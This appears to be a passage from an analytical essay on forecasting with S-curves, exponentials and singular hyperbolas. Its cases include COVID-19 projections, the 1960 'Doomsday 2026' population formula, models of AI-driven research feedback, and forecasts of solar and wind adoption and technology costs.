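The most influential forecasts came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. It fitted S-curves to cumulative deaths in each American state and in late March forecast about 81,000 deaths nationwide by July. The United States passed that number in mid-May. Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) point out in *Caution Warranted* that the forecast for New York rose from 10,243 deaths to 15,546 in three days.

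*Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) checked IHME's 95% prediction intervals against the next day's deaths. Between 30 March and 2 April, deaths fell outside the interval in 51% to 76% of states, instead of the expected 5%. The curve's ceiling hardly affects a forecast one day ahead, so these misses show mainly that the model underestimated the noise in daily counts. Later in April the intervals covered far more of the outcomes, but largely because they were much wider.

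### Where S-curves have worked

S-curves forecast the plateau much better once the inflection point has passed. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* refitted an S-curve to the second phase of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto every two days. The inflection point came on 24 May, and the method could confirm it a week later. Data up to 25 May gave a final size of 223 cases, data up to 29 May gave 271, and every fit from 2 June onwards gave about 249.

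Alberti and Faranda (2020), in *On the uncertainty of real-time predictions of epidemic growths*, fitted logistic curves to COVID-19 counts for China and Italy. Fits to the first week were very uncertain, and fits to the first 30 days were much less so. But in the Italian regions, even the 30-day fits predicted the following days poorly. Alberti and Faranda attribute this partly to changes in testing and in people's behaviour.

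Some forecasts made just before the turning point have also succeeded. *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown* reports a forecast, completed on 10 April 2022, that correctly put the turning point on 13 April and the 300,000th infection on 14 April. The forecast gave three or four days' notice in a city already under a strict lockdown, and one accurate forecast could be luck.

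### What helps

Knowing the ceiling from a source outside the data helps most. In the first row of the table, the last observation is at a tenth of the ceiling and the noise is 10%. If the forecaster knows the ceiling and the curve really is logistic, the standard error of the inflection date there is only about 0.15 of a step. An approximate ceiling also helps, because with the early exponential fixed, doubling the ceiling delays the inflection point by one early doubling time. A tenfold error in the ceiling therefore moves the date by 3.3 doubling times.

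Some quantities have an obvious ceiling, such as the 100% limit on the share of households that adopt a technology. For an epidemic, the ceiling in the simplest theory is the share $z$ of the population eventually infected, which solves $z = 1 - e^{-R_0 z}$, where $R_0$ is the number of people each case infects at first. An $R_0$ of 2 gives about 80% and an $R_0$ of 3 gives about 94%, so a rough estimate of $R_0$ is enough to place the ceiling. But in 2020, lockdowns and caution ended many first waves of COVID-19 far below that level, and the relevant ceiling depended on policy.

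Knowing the early growth rate helps less. In the nine-point example, it cuts the standard error of the ceiling by about 40%. With the last observation at 30% of the ceiling and 10% noise, the typical error falls from a factor of 1.7 to a factor of 1.4. With the last observation at 10% of the ceiling, the error is still a factor of nearly 3.

Knowing when growth will slow can also improve a forecast. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* examined the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016. Estimates of the final size settled only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. But mosquitoes, which spread the virus, become scarce from May each year, so the turning point was probably before May. With a turning point fixed in advance, the estimates converged as data arrived, and they were more accurate the closer the assumed date was to the real one.

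Forecasters can also borrow the shape of the curve from similar cases that have already levelled off. IHME did this, and its forecasts illustrate the risk. Jewell and colleagues note that very few places had complete curves in March 2020. The most complete came from Hubei, the Chinese province where the epidemic began, which had imposed stricter measures than most other places would. A pool of finished curves over-represents cases that levelled off early. To avoid this, the forecaster needs to include cases that are still growing, even though their ceilings are unknown.

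### Growth has to end somewhere

Defenders of S-curves reply that nothing grows exponentially forever in a finite world, so an exponential is certain to be wrong, while an S-curve at least has the right general shape. Over a long enough horizon they are right. At the 3.6-day doubling time that GaneshKumar and colleagues estimated, India's 499 cases would have exceeded its population in about eleven weeks. India had roughly 250,000 confirmed cases by then, more than twice the logistic's ceiling of 111,185, but the exponential was more than five thousand times too high.

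Over shorter horizons the argument has much less force, because it establishes that a ceiling exists without saying where. If the current level is a share $s$ of the ceiling, then after $h$ early doubling times a logistic will have multiplied by

$$\frac{2^h}{1 + s\,(2^h - 1)}$$

The table gives this multiple for three possible ceilings, beside the exponential.

| Early doubling times ahead | Exponential | Ceiling 1,000 times current level | Ceiling 100 times | Ceiling 10 times |
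|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 24 | 7.8 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 56 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 | 9.9 |

One doubling ahead, the exponential is at most 10% too high in any of these cases. Three doublings ahead, it is 7% too high if the true ceiling is a hundred times the current level and 70% too high if it is ten times. An S-curve with the usual bias, which puts the ceiling at twice the current level, would be too low by a factor of at least 3.7 in the first case and 2.4 in the second. If the true ceiling is ten times the current level, the two errors are about equal five doublings ahead. Ten doublings ahead, the exponential is about a hundred times too high, while the S-curve is too low by only a factor of five.

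A distant physical limit has little effect on a forecast of the next few doublings. A ceiling at 1,000 times the current level lowers a forecast five doublings ahead by only 3%. Forecasting an earlier slowdown requires evidence of a nearer ceiling, such as a count of the remaining customers or a shortage of an input that growth depends on. Without such evidence, the exponential is a reasonable forecast for one or two doublings. Beyond that, the forecast should be a range calculated from several plausible ceilings.

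## When should anyone believe a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date?

Between about 1700 and the 1960s, the percentage growth rate of world population rose as the population grew, whereas in a logistic curve it falls. The simplest curves with a rising rate of this kind reach infinity on a fixed date. No population can do that, so a forecaster who finds that such a curve fits has to decide how much of the curve before that date to believe.

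### How growth reaches infinity in finite time

Under the growth law $dy/dt = ky^r$, the percentage growth rate is $g = ky^{r-1}$. When $r$ is above 1, this rate rises with the level. Dividing the growth law by $y^r$ and integrating gives

$$\frac{1}{y^{r-1}} = (r-1)\,k\,(t^*-t), \qquad\text{so}\qquad y = \left[(r-1)\,k\,(t^*-t)\right]^{-1/(r-1)}$$

The left side of the first equation reaches zero at $t^*$, where $y$ becomes infinite. The constant of integration, $t^*$, depends on the starting level.

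Each time $y$ doubles, the time left until $t^*$ and the doubling time both shrink by a factor of $2^{r-1}$. With $r = 2$, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 32 years, the next ones take 16, 8, 4 and so on, and the infinite series of doublings takes 64 years in total. With $r = 1.5$, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before. At $r = 1$, the doubling time is constant and there is no singular date.

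The time left before the curve reaches infinity is $1/((r-1)g)$, so a small change in $r$ near 1 moves the date greatly. A quantity now growing at 2% a year would reach infinity in 50 years if $r$ is 2, 500 years if $r$ is 1.1, and 5,000 years if $r$ is 1.01.

Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. Ord replaces $ky^r$ with a general function $f(y)$ and adds up the time that each small rise in $y$ takes:

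$$t^* - t_0 = \int_{y_0}^{\infty}\frac{dy}{f(y)}$$

A singularity exists only if this integral is finite. It is infinite for $f(y) = y\log y$, where $y$ grows as an exponential of an exponential, but finite for $f(y) = y(\log y)^2$. The integral runs over unobserved levels, so measurements over a limited range can't show whether a singularity lies ahead. For example, growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months fit a curve that is quadratic on a log scale and never becomes infinite.

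### Doomsday, Friday 13 November 2026

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an article in *Science* with the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They reasoned that people, unlike most animals, can communicate and cooperate against nature, so a larger population might be a more productive one. They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and least squares gave them

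$$N = \frac{1.79\times 10^{11}}{(2026.87-t)^{0.99}}$$

This corresponds to $r = 2.01$. The estimates typically differed from the curve by 7%. The fitted date had a margin of 5.5 years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, in billions of people at the middle of each year.

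| Year | Formula | UN estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | about 470 | 8.3 |

For three decades, population ran slightly ahead of the formula. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a check titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern writes in *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) that population began to fall behind around 1993, halfway to the predicted doomsday.

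The growth rate had fallen behind the formula earlier. It peaked at 2.3% in 1963, according to Our World in Data, when the formula implied 1.6%. By 1980 the formula implied 2.1%, but the actual rate had fallen to about 1.8%. The total was still above the formula's figure only because growth in the 1960s had been so fast. Anyone who plotted the growth rate against the population, the check for a hyperbola described in the first section, could have seen the break well before 1993.

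Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the formula required the population to be doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. UN projections in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) put the actual population at 8.30 billion in July 2026, growing by 0.83% a year, a rate at which it would take 84 years to double. The UN expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, as Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) reports. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for 2026 and a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092.

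Cohen attributes the failure to von Foerster not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. Women had four on average in the mid-1970s and have about 2.2 now. But the 1960 article did discuss this possibility. It proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control to hold population steady, and estimated that this would require cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed in the singularity and expected some limit or control to prevent it. On that reading, the curve was a warning about what would happen if nothing changed, and it worked reasonably well as one.

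An exponential would have forecast the 2026 population better. Starting from the formula's 1960 level and growing at the formula's 1960 rate of 1.5%, population would have reached 7.5 billion in 2026, about 10% below the actual figure. That is partly luck, because actual growth first rose well above 1.5% and then fell well below it. For 1993, the exponential would have given only 4.6 billion, while the hyperbola almost exactly matched the actual population of 5.6 billion.

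### Why the date is fragile

For any $r$ above 1, the growth law implies that

$$\text{time left} = \frac{g}{dg/dt}$$

A growth rate of 2% that is rising by 0.04 percentage points a year implies a singularity in 50 years. If the rate is rising by only 0.02 points a year, the singularity is 100 years away, and if the rate stops rising, there is no singularity. The growth rate of world population stopped rising in 1963, three years after the article "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" appeared.

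The speed at which the growth rate rises is the curvature of the series on a log scale. The nine-observation example showed that curvature is much harder to estimate than level or slope. The singular date depends on the reciprocal of the curvature, so the estimated date moves towards infinity as the estimated curvature approaches zero.

Suppose those nine observations, at $t = -4$ to $4$, have 10% noise and follow a hyperbola with $r = 2$ that becomes infinite at $t = 12$, eight steps after the last one. Both the quantity and its growth rate double over the period, so the acceleration is strong. If the forecaster knows that $r$ is 2, the standard error of the singular date is about 1.7 steps. If the forecaster has to estimate $r$ as well, the standard error is about 17 steps, so in practice the data cannot rule out a curve with no singularity. With $r$ unknown, the noise would have to be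 only 1% to bring the standard error back to 1.7 steps.

The estimate of the singular date $t^*$ gets much worse when the exponent on $(t^*-t)$ is also fitted, because a later date with a larger exponent produces almost the same curve over the observed years. Yakovenko (2025) reports in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted world population up to 2000 with singular dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. Given the scatter in the data, Yakovenko treats all three exponents as consistent with a simple hyperbola, whose exponent is 1. If so, the data can't distinguish between the three dates either. *End of the world in 2026?*, which lets readers adjust the curve, suggests that a date near 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well.

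The margin of 5.5 years in the 1960 article looks far too narrow. It measured how much the scatter of the 24 estimates could move the date, assuming a single equation had governed population for two thousand years. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that, with the evidence available in their times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

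Yakovenko's refit, which uses data from 10,000 BCE to 2023, casts doubt on the single equation. He finds that the hyperbola with a date near 2030 holds only from about 1700 to 2000. Before 1700, population follows a slower curve that reaches infinity in 3130, so even a perfect fit to the earlier data would have missed the later date by eleven centuries. Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and the mass use of fossil fuels, which no one could have predicted by fitting a curve to the years before 1700.

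He also replaces the singularity with a peak by adding a term that keeps the reciprocal of population from reaching zero. The new curve follows the data from 1700 to 2023 closely and peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030. He rejects the later singular dates because this curve cannot fit the years after 2000 with them, so his choice of 2030 depends on the correction he chose. The forecast already conflicts with UN figures. His equation implies growth of less than 0.4% in 2026, less than half the UN's figure, and the UN's population estimate has passed his peak, though he fitted a World Bank series that runs slightly lower.

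### Long-run economic growth

Singular curves deserve more attention when a theory predicts them. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer argued that more people produce more inventions, and that before modern times better technology mostly led to larger populations instead of higher incomes. He found that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size over the last million years.

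Yakovenko derives the same feedback from two equations. Let $F$ stand for accumulated knowledge, technology and infrastructure. Population grows at a rate proportional to $F$, and $F$ grows at a rate proportional to population:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{F}{C_F}\,N, \qquad \frac{dF}{dt} = \frac{N}{C}\,F$$

Dividing the first equation by $C$ and the second by $C_F$ makes their right-hand sides equal, so $F/C_F - N/C$ is constant. If that constant is $1/T$, the growth rate of population is $1/T + N/C$. This rate is nearly constant while $N$ is small, so population grows almost exponentially, and nearly proportional to $N$ once $N$ is large, so growth becomes almost hyperbolic.

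Kremer compared regions, which doesn't require fitting a curve through time. Rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa about 12,000 years ago. If more people produce more ideas, the larger landmasses should have advanced further by the time Europeans arrived, and their population densities around 1500 follow that order. This supports the feedback between population and ideas but is only weak evidence about the exponent, because there are so few regions and they also differed in crops, animals and climate.

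In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a model to estimates of the world's total economic output from 10,000 BCE onwards. The model allows faster-than-exponential growth and adds random shocks at every moment, so each simulation takes a different path and the forecast is a distribution of dates. Output became infinite in nearly all the simulations, with a median date of 2047. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the model left something out, such as the limits of natural resources.

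The shocks make this distribution reflect uncertainty better than a single date would, but it still covers only the futures that one family of equations allows. The data are also weak. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), objected that estimates of ancient population and output are too unreliable to show that growth accelerated smoothly. Nobody counted the world's people in 5000 BCE, so scholars built such figures from scattered archaeological evidence and assumptions about how growth proceeded. A model fitted to these figures partly reproduces those assumptions.

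The main alternative to a hyperbola is a few long periods of growth at a roughly steady rate, with the rate jumping at the adoption of farming and at the Industrial Revolution. A few exponentials, each faster than the last, can look very much like a hyperbola when observations are sparse. A hyperbola implies that growth will keep speeding up, while the alternative implies a steady rate until some new jump, which the data can't date. Yakovenko's break around 1700 fits the alternative better.

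In *1960*, Alexander (2019) argues that the feedback weakened when population growth slowed. In Kremer's loop, extra output supports more people, who have more ideas, but since the 1960s richer societies have had fewer children. Machines made up for some of the loss but did not do research. Alexander suggests that artificial intelligence might restore the loop, because money could be spent on AI researchers.

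### Which feedbacks give singular growth

Economists have modelled such a loop, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. In the version that Ord discusses, $A$ is the efficiency of AI software, and the amount of research labour is the available computing power times $A$. With computing power fixed, the growth law becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\,1+\lambda-\beta}$$

Here λ measures how well extra researchers add to each other's work. It is at most 1, and lower if they duplicate effort. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Growth is singular if λ is greater than β and slower than exponential if λ is less than β. Estimates of both are rough, so if they are close together, we can't tell from the data which kind of growth we are seeing.

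Ord's main objection to these models is that real feedback comes in steps. A new AI system has to be designed and trained before it can help with the next one, and the time this takes is the generation time. If every generation takes a fixed time, however short, only finitely many fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the quantity can't become infinite however large the gains are. Under the law $dA/dt = A^2$, $A$ reaches infinity on a finite date if growth is continuous, but grows as an exponential of an exponential if the law is applied in equal steps.

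He proves that growth in steps is singular only if two conditions hold. The generation times must shrink fast enough for infinitely many of them to add up to a finite total, and $A$ must grow without bound over those generations. The gains can stay the same size. For example, if $A$ increases by 1 each generation and each generation takes half as long as the previous one, $A$ reaches infinity in a finite time.

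A thought experiment that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 satisfies both conditions. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years and AI then takes over the research. Each doubling now halves the time to the next, so the doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, and infinitely many of them finish within four years. The experiment requires each new chip to take ever less time to design and manufacture. Ord thinks it very unlikely that any real generation time can shrink towards zero. He expects growth to speed up until the generation time reaches its minimum, then continue as a faster exponential, and eventually level off.

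World population is a simpler example. Women of childbearing age are about a quarter of the world's people, so by 2023 each would have needed to have more than one baby a year for population to keep up with the doomsday formula. A forecaster who asked in 1960 how short the feedback loop could become would have known that the curve had to fail before its date, whatever happened to family size.

### What a singular fit is good for

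Physicists usually treat a singularity in an equation as a sign that the equation stops applying somewhere before it. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the doomsday curve, a hyperbola, as a first approximation to a stronger feedback equation. The approximation is valid only while the feedback has a small effect on growth, so it fails near the singular date, where the effect is large. A singular date is therefore better read as the latest date for a change in the growth pattern, if growth keeps accelerating until then. For population, the change came 63 years before the singular date.

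Some quantities can reach infinity without anything dramatic happening, because of how analysts define them. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which becomes infinite when a machine's reliability reaches 100%. He notes that METR's time horizon, to which some analysts have fitted superexponential curves, behaves similarly. A model with an infinite time horizon would complete the kinds of tasks in the test with perfect reliability, but it could still lack abilities that the test doesn't measure.

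A hyperbola also looks more like an exponential in the near future than its rise to infinity suggests. The table compares the simplest hyperbola ($r = 2$) with an exponential that has the same current level and growth rate.

| Share of the time left that has passed | Hyperbola has multiplied by | Exponential has multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 4.0 | 2.1 |
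| 90% | 10 | 2.5 |

During the first quarter of the time left before the singular date, the hyperbola and the exponential differ by at most 4%, so a forecaster gains little by using the hyperbola. Later the difference is large, but the forecast then depends on the singular date, which a short series can't determine. The hyperbola is useful somewhere in between, as it was for population between about 1970 and 1993.

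To use a singular curve there, a forecaster needs evidence of the feedback that is independent of the curve, such as measurements showing that a larger stock of the quantity produces proportionally faster growth. The growth rate should still be rising in the latest data. The feedback loop should also be able to get faster, so the forecaster should estimate its shortest possible duration and end the forecast before the curve requires a shorter one. With only ten or twenty observations, fixing $r$ from the theory makes the date look much more precise, as the nine-point example showed, but the added precision comes from the theory, not the data. A forecast should show the results for several values of $r$, including 1.

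## How have different curves fared in forecasting technology costs and adoption?

Researchers have hundreds of technologies to test curves on, compared with only one world population. They can fit a curve to each technology's early years and count how often it comes close to the later data. They have done this for both cost and adoption (how much of a market a technology has reached).

### Three models of adoption

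In the 1930s American farmers began to replace ordinary corn seed with hybrids, which yielded 15 to 20% more per acre. The economist Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic to the share of corn acreage under hybrids in each state and in smaller districts. Three numbers then described each area: when adoption started, how fast it went and where it levelled off. If $P$ is the share and $K$ its ceiling,

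$$\ln\frac{P}{K-P} = a + bt$$

so the left side rises along a straight line with slope $b$.

Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, dated the start of adoption to the year hybrids reached 10% of an area's acreage. Parts of Iowa reached that share in 1936. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the log-odds of adoption are $\ln(10/90) = -2.2$ in 1936. At a slope of 1.00 per year, they reach zero (a 50% share) in 1938 and +2.2 (90%) in 1940. At half that slope, the share reaches 90% in about 1945.

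Griliches also explained why the numbers differed. Hybrids gave about the same percentage gain everywhere, so farmers on rich land gained more bushels and switched faster. In the dry west of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, hybrids often weren't profitable, and adoption levelled off at 30 to 60%. He warned that a ceiling is "not unique or constant", because better hybrids would raise it.

In 1971 John Fisher and Robert Pry fixed the ceiling, $K$, at 100%, which left only a starting date and a slope to estimate. Their model assumes that a new product eventually takes the whole market from an old one. It would have badly overestimated adoption in western Kansas. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) objects that technologies interact in several ways, not only by competing.

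Frank Bass's 1969 model also covers how adoption starts. In a logistic, growth is proportional to the number of existing users, so a product with no users never spreads. Bass added buyers who don't wait for anyone else. If $F$ is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought,

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = (p + qF)(1-F)$$

where $p$ is the rate at which people buy on their own and $q$ is the strength of imitation. With $p$ at 0.03 and $q$ at 0.38, which are fairly typical for consumer products, sales peak about six years after launch, when 46% of the eventual buyers have bought. With $p$ at zero, the equation is the logistic again. The forecaster still has to know how many eventual buyers there are, which is the ceiling problem in another form.

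### Logistic or Gompertz

The choice between the two most common S-curves, the logistic and the Gompertz, can affect the forecast ceiling more than the data do. Suppose a technology was growing at 40% a year when it had 5% of its market, and at 30% a year when it had 10%. In a logistic curve, the growth rate falls by the same amount with each extra point of market share, so it reaches zero at a ceiling of 25%. In a Gompertz curve, it falls by the same amount with each doubling of market share, so it reaches zero after three more doublings from 10%, at a ceiling of 80%.

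The choice of curve affects the forecast of peak growth much less than the forecast of the ceiling. The technology is now adding 3 points of market share a year. The logistic peaks at 3.1 points a year and the Gompertz at 4.2, about a third higher, while their ceilings differ threefold.

*Technological forecasting models and their applications in capital recovery*, an Iowa State University dissertation, found that how well a growth model fitted past data was only weakly related to how well it forecast, so a close fit is little help in choosing a curve. The dissertation compared six models on 22 historical cases from several industries. It also covered ten telephone companies' switch from electromechanical to computer-controlled exchanges.

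### How fast can wind and solar power grow?

Forecasters have applied S-curves to wind and solar power more than to almost any other recent technology, because climate plans depend on how fast the two can spread. *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (2021), by Aleh Cherp and colleagues, fitted S-curves to the records of 60 countries and estimated each country's peak growth, which in a logistic is $kL/4$, instead of forecasting ceilings. The estimates came from countries whose growth seemed to have peaked already, because their output was more than half the fitted ceiling.

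At its peak, onshore wind typically grew by 0.8% of a country's electricity supply a year, and solar by 0.6%. Half of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C need worldwide growth above 1.3% of supply a year for wind and 1.4% for solar. Cherp and colleagues concluded that it may be hard to match even the fastest countries.

Baumgärtner (2025), in *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement*, tested the estimates against newer data. The 2021 paper used records up to 2019 and classed 17 countries as past their peak growth in solar and 27 in wind. By 2021 or 2022, 41 of these 44 records showed faster growth than the fitted peak. Baumgärtner measured actual growth as the fastest three-year average, which noise can push up. But the same measure agreed with the fitted peaks in 2019, so noise doesn't explain the gap.

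He traces the failure to the rule for choosing countries. When noise makes a country's growth look slow, the fitted ceiling drops and the country counts as past its peak, whereas growth that looks fast raises the ceiling and excludes the country. The sample therefore over-represents temporary slowdowns. By this rule, Finland's wind power was past its peak before 2010, short of it from 2011 to 2017, and past it again from 2018.

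Mobile phones have finished spreading, so they show how large this error can get. Baumgärtner applied the same method to them, using only the data up to successive dates. With data up to the early 1990s, the estimated typical national peak was about 1% of the population a year. It rose to about 4% with data to 1998, about 10% with data to 2000, and 13.3% with the complete record.

Three members of the 2021 team answered part of this criticism in a later model. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, accept that fitted ceilings are unstable but maintain that peak growth is fairly robust. They also find that wind and solar power grow in pulses in many countries, with a slowdown and then a new spurt when policy changes. A single S-curve treats the first slowdown as the approach to the ceiling.

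Their model, PROLONG, simulates 13,000 imaginary worlds, each with 150 countries that adopt the technology at different times, in one pulse or two. The researchers use machine learning to find how early national growth relates to later global growth in these worlds, then apply that relation to the real countries. The table shows forecasts for 2023 made from data up to 2015, as shares of the world's electricity.

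| Method | Onshore wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 13% | 12% |
| Logistic | 5% | 1.5% |
| PROLONG, middle forecast | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Actual share in 2023 | 7% | 5.3% |

For solar, the exponential forecast was too high by a factor of 2.3 and the logistic forecast was too low by a factor of 3.5. Averaging the two on a log scale gives forecasts of 8.1% for wind and 4.2% for solar, which are nearly as good as PROLONG's and much simpler to produce. This test covers only two technologies and one starting date, but it agrees with the earlier evidence for combining forecasts.

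PROLONG's own success should be discounted somewhat, because Jakhmola and colleagues had information that a forecaster in 2015 lacked. They already knew that growth had come in pulses. They also built three versions, with one pulse, two pulses or a mixture, and kept whichever did best in hindcasts for each technology. PROLONG forecasts that solar will supply 12.3% of electricity in 2030, with a 90% range of 8.5 to 18.1%. By 2050 the range widens to 10 to 47%.

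Other published limits on solar growth have failed more clearly. Baumgärtner lists four papers from 2009 to 2017 that used the history of earlier technologies to cap growth at 26%, 7%, 15% and 20% a year, but solar generation has grown by roughly 30% a year for three decades. Most of the caps were adequate for wind, which has grown by about 20% a year. The caps failed for solar partly because of which technologies the papers chose for comparison. The paper with the 15% cap used around 40 technologies but left out mobile phones and the internet, which had both grown by as much as 30% a year.

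A forecast with a fitted ceiling was no more accurate. In 2017 Hansen, Narbel and Aksnes fitted logistic curves to data up to 2015 and concluded that wind and solar capacity together would level off at about 1,800 gigawatts in 2030. Their combined capacity had reached 2,400 gigawatts by 2023.

### Flat outlooks and growing additions

The best-known underestimates of solar growth are in the *World Energy Outlook*, published every year by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments. The 2010 edition projected 180 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2024. The world reached that figure in January 2015, according to an Energy Watch Group report described by pv magazine. The German broadcaster DW reported that capacity was 402 gigawatts by the end of 2017, including 99 gigawatts added that year.

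Jonathan Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses Auke Hoekstra's well-known chart of the IEA's solar projections. In each edition, the IEA's main scenario kept yearly installations at about their current level. Installations then grew, so the next edition started from a higher level and again kept them flat. The 2018 edition even projected that yearly additions would decline until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

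If yearly additions stay flat, total capacity grows in a straight line. An S-curve is also straight at its inflection point, so the outlooks in effect put the inflection at the present date year after year, as logistic fits to early data tend to do. If additions grow by 30% a year, a flat projection of additions is too low by a factor of 3.7 after five years.

The IEA defends its projections as scenarios. According to Carbon Brief, the 2025 edition repeats that none of them "should be regarded as a forecast". In the main scenarios, the agency assumed certain government policies and worked out the consequences. pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics* quotes the agency's director, Fatih Birol, as saying in 2015 that its solar projections reflected government support on the day it made them, and that its projections for hydropower and wind had been "on the dot".

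The defence is partly right, since governments did add support that no fixed-policy scenario could include. But the IEA also published explicit forecasts, and they flattened too. The world added 153 gigawatts of total renewable capacity in 2015. According to Carbon Brief, the agency then forecast 148 gigawatts for 2016, 134 for 2017 and 131 for 2018. In 2017 solar and wind alone added about 151 gigawatts. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* reports that in 2021 the agency's forecast for that year was nearly 40% above the one it had made a year earlier. Birol's claim about wind is also hard to reconcile with the Energy Watch Group's finding that wind capacity in 2010 was 260% above the agency's 2002 projection for that year and 104% above its 2004 projection.

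Like the IEA, Greenpeace, which wanted solar power to grow, projected too little of it, according to a guest article on Carbon Brief. The IEA's projections of total energy demand, however, have largely been accurate, according to a check of every edition from 1993 to 2022 that pv magazine summarises. Demand grows slowly, so a nearly flat projection works much better for it than for a quantity that doubles every three years.

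People who extended the exponential made the opposite mistake. In 2015 the economists Doyne Farmer and François Lafond noted that a simple extrapolation would have solar supplying 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2023 it supplied 5.3% of electricity, which is only part of energy use.

The latest complete data, for 2023, show an inflection point in global onshore wind but none in solar, where growth is still accelerating. Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (2024) reports that the main scenario in the IEA's 2024 outlook has solar generation quadrupling by 2030. That is above the middle half of PROLONG's range, so the IEA is now more optimistic about solar than a leading S-curve model. The current-policies scenario in the IEA's 2025 outlook is lower and falls within the middle half.

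### Which law describes falling costs?

Cost forecasts have a longer record of careful testing than adoption forecasts. For *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected 10 to 39 years of annual cost and production data for each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They tested six formulas by hindcasting, which meant fitting each formula to a technology's early data, forecasting the later years, and repeating this as more years were added to the fit.

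| Formula | What cost depends on | Forecasting record |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | Time | Close behind Wright, slightly worse far ahead |
| Wright | Total production to date | Best |
| Wright, lagged | Total production a year earlier | Similar to Wright |
| Goddard | Production in the current year | Worst at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Total and current production | Worst at long range |
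| Nordhaus | Time and total production | Fitted the past well, forecast badly |

Moore's law originally concerned transistors on a chip, but in its general form it is an exponential fall in cost over time. Wright's law, proposed for aircraft by the engineer Theodore Wright in 1936, is a power law in which each doubling of total production cuts cost by the same percentage. Two other formulas each combine two causes of falling cost, which adds a parameter. Both forecast worse than Moore's and Wright's laws, and Nagy and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

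Moore's and Wright's laws performed alike because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. If total production grows as $e^{gt}$ and cost falls as production to the power $-w$, then cost falls as $e^{-wgt}$, which is Moore's law with a rate of $wg$. For solar modules, costs fell by about 10% a year while generation grew by about 30%, so $w$ is about 0.38, which means cost falls by 23% with each doubling of production.

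The two laws give different forecasts when production growth changes. If growth in solar production slowed to 15% a year, Wright's law would predict that costs fall by about 5% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 10%. After ten years, costs would be 59% of today's under Wright's law and 37% under Moore's law. Using Wright's law therefore requires a production forecast, which involves all the difficulties of forecasting adoption. Production rarely slowed in the historical record, so we can't use it to tell which law is right when it does. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirmed that Wright's law is only slightly more accurate, and found that the two laws mostly err in the same direction by similar amounts.

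### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, changed the model of the noise and kept the exponential. In an ordinary fitted line, a bad year has no effect on later years. In their model, a random walk with drift, each shock stays:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $y$ is the logarithm of cost, μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest observation plus τ times the estimated drift. With $m$ yearly changes, the estimated drift is the last value minus the first, divided by $m$.

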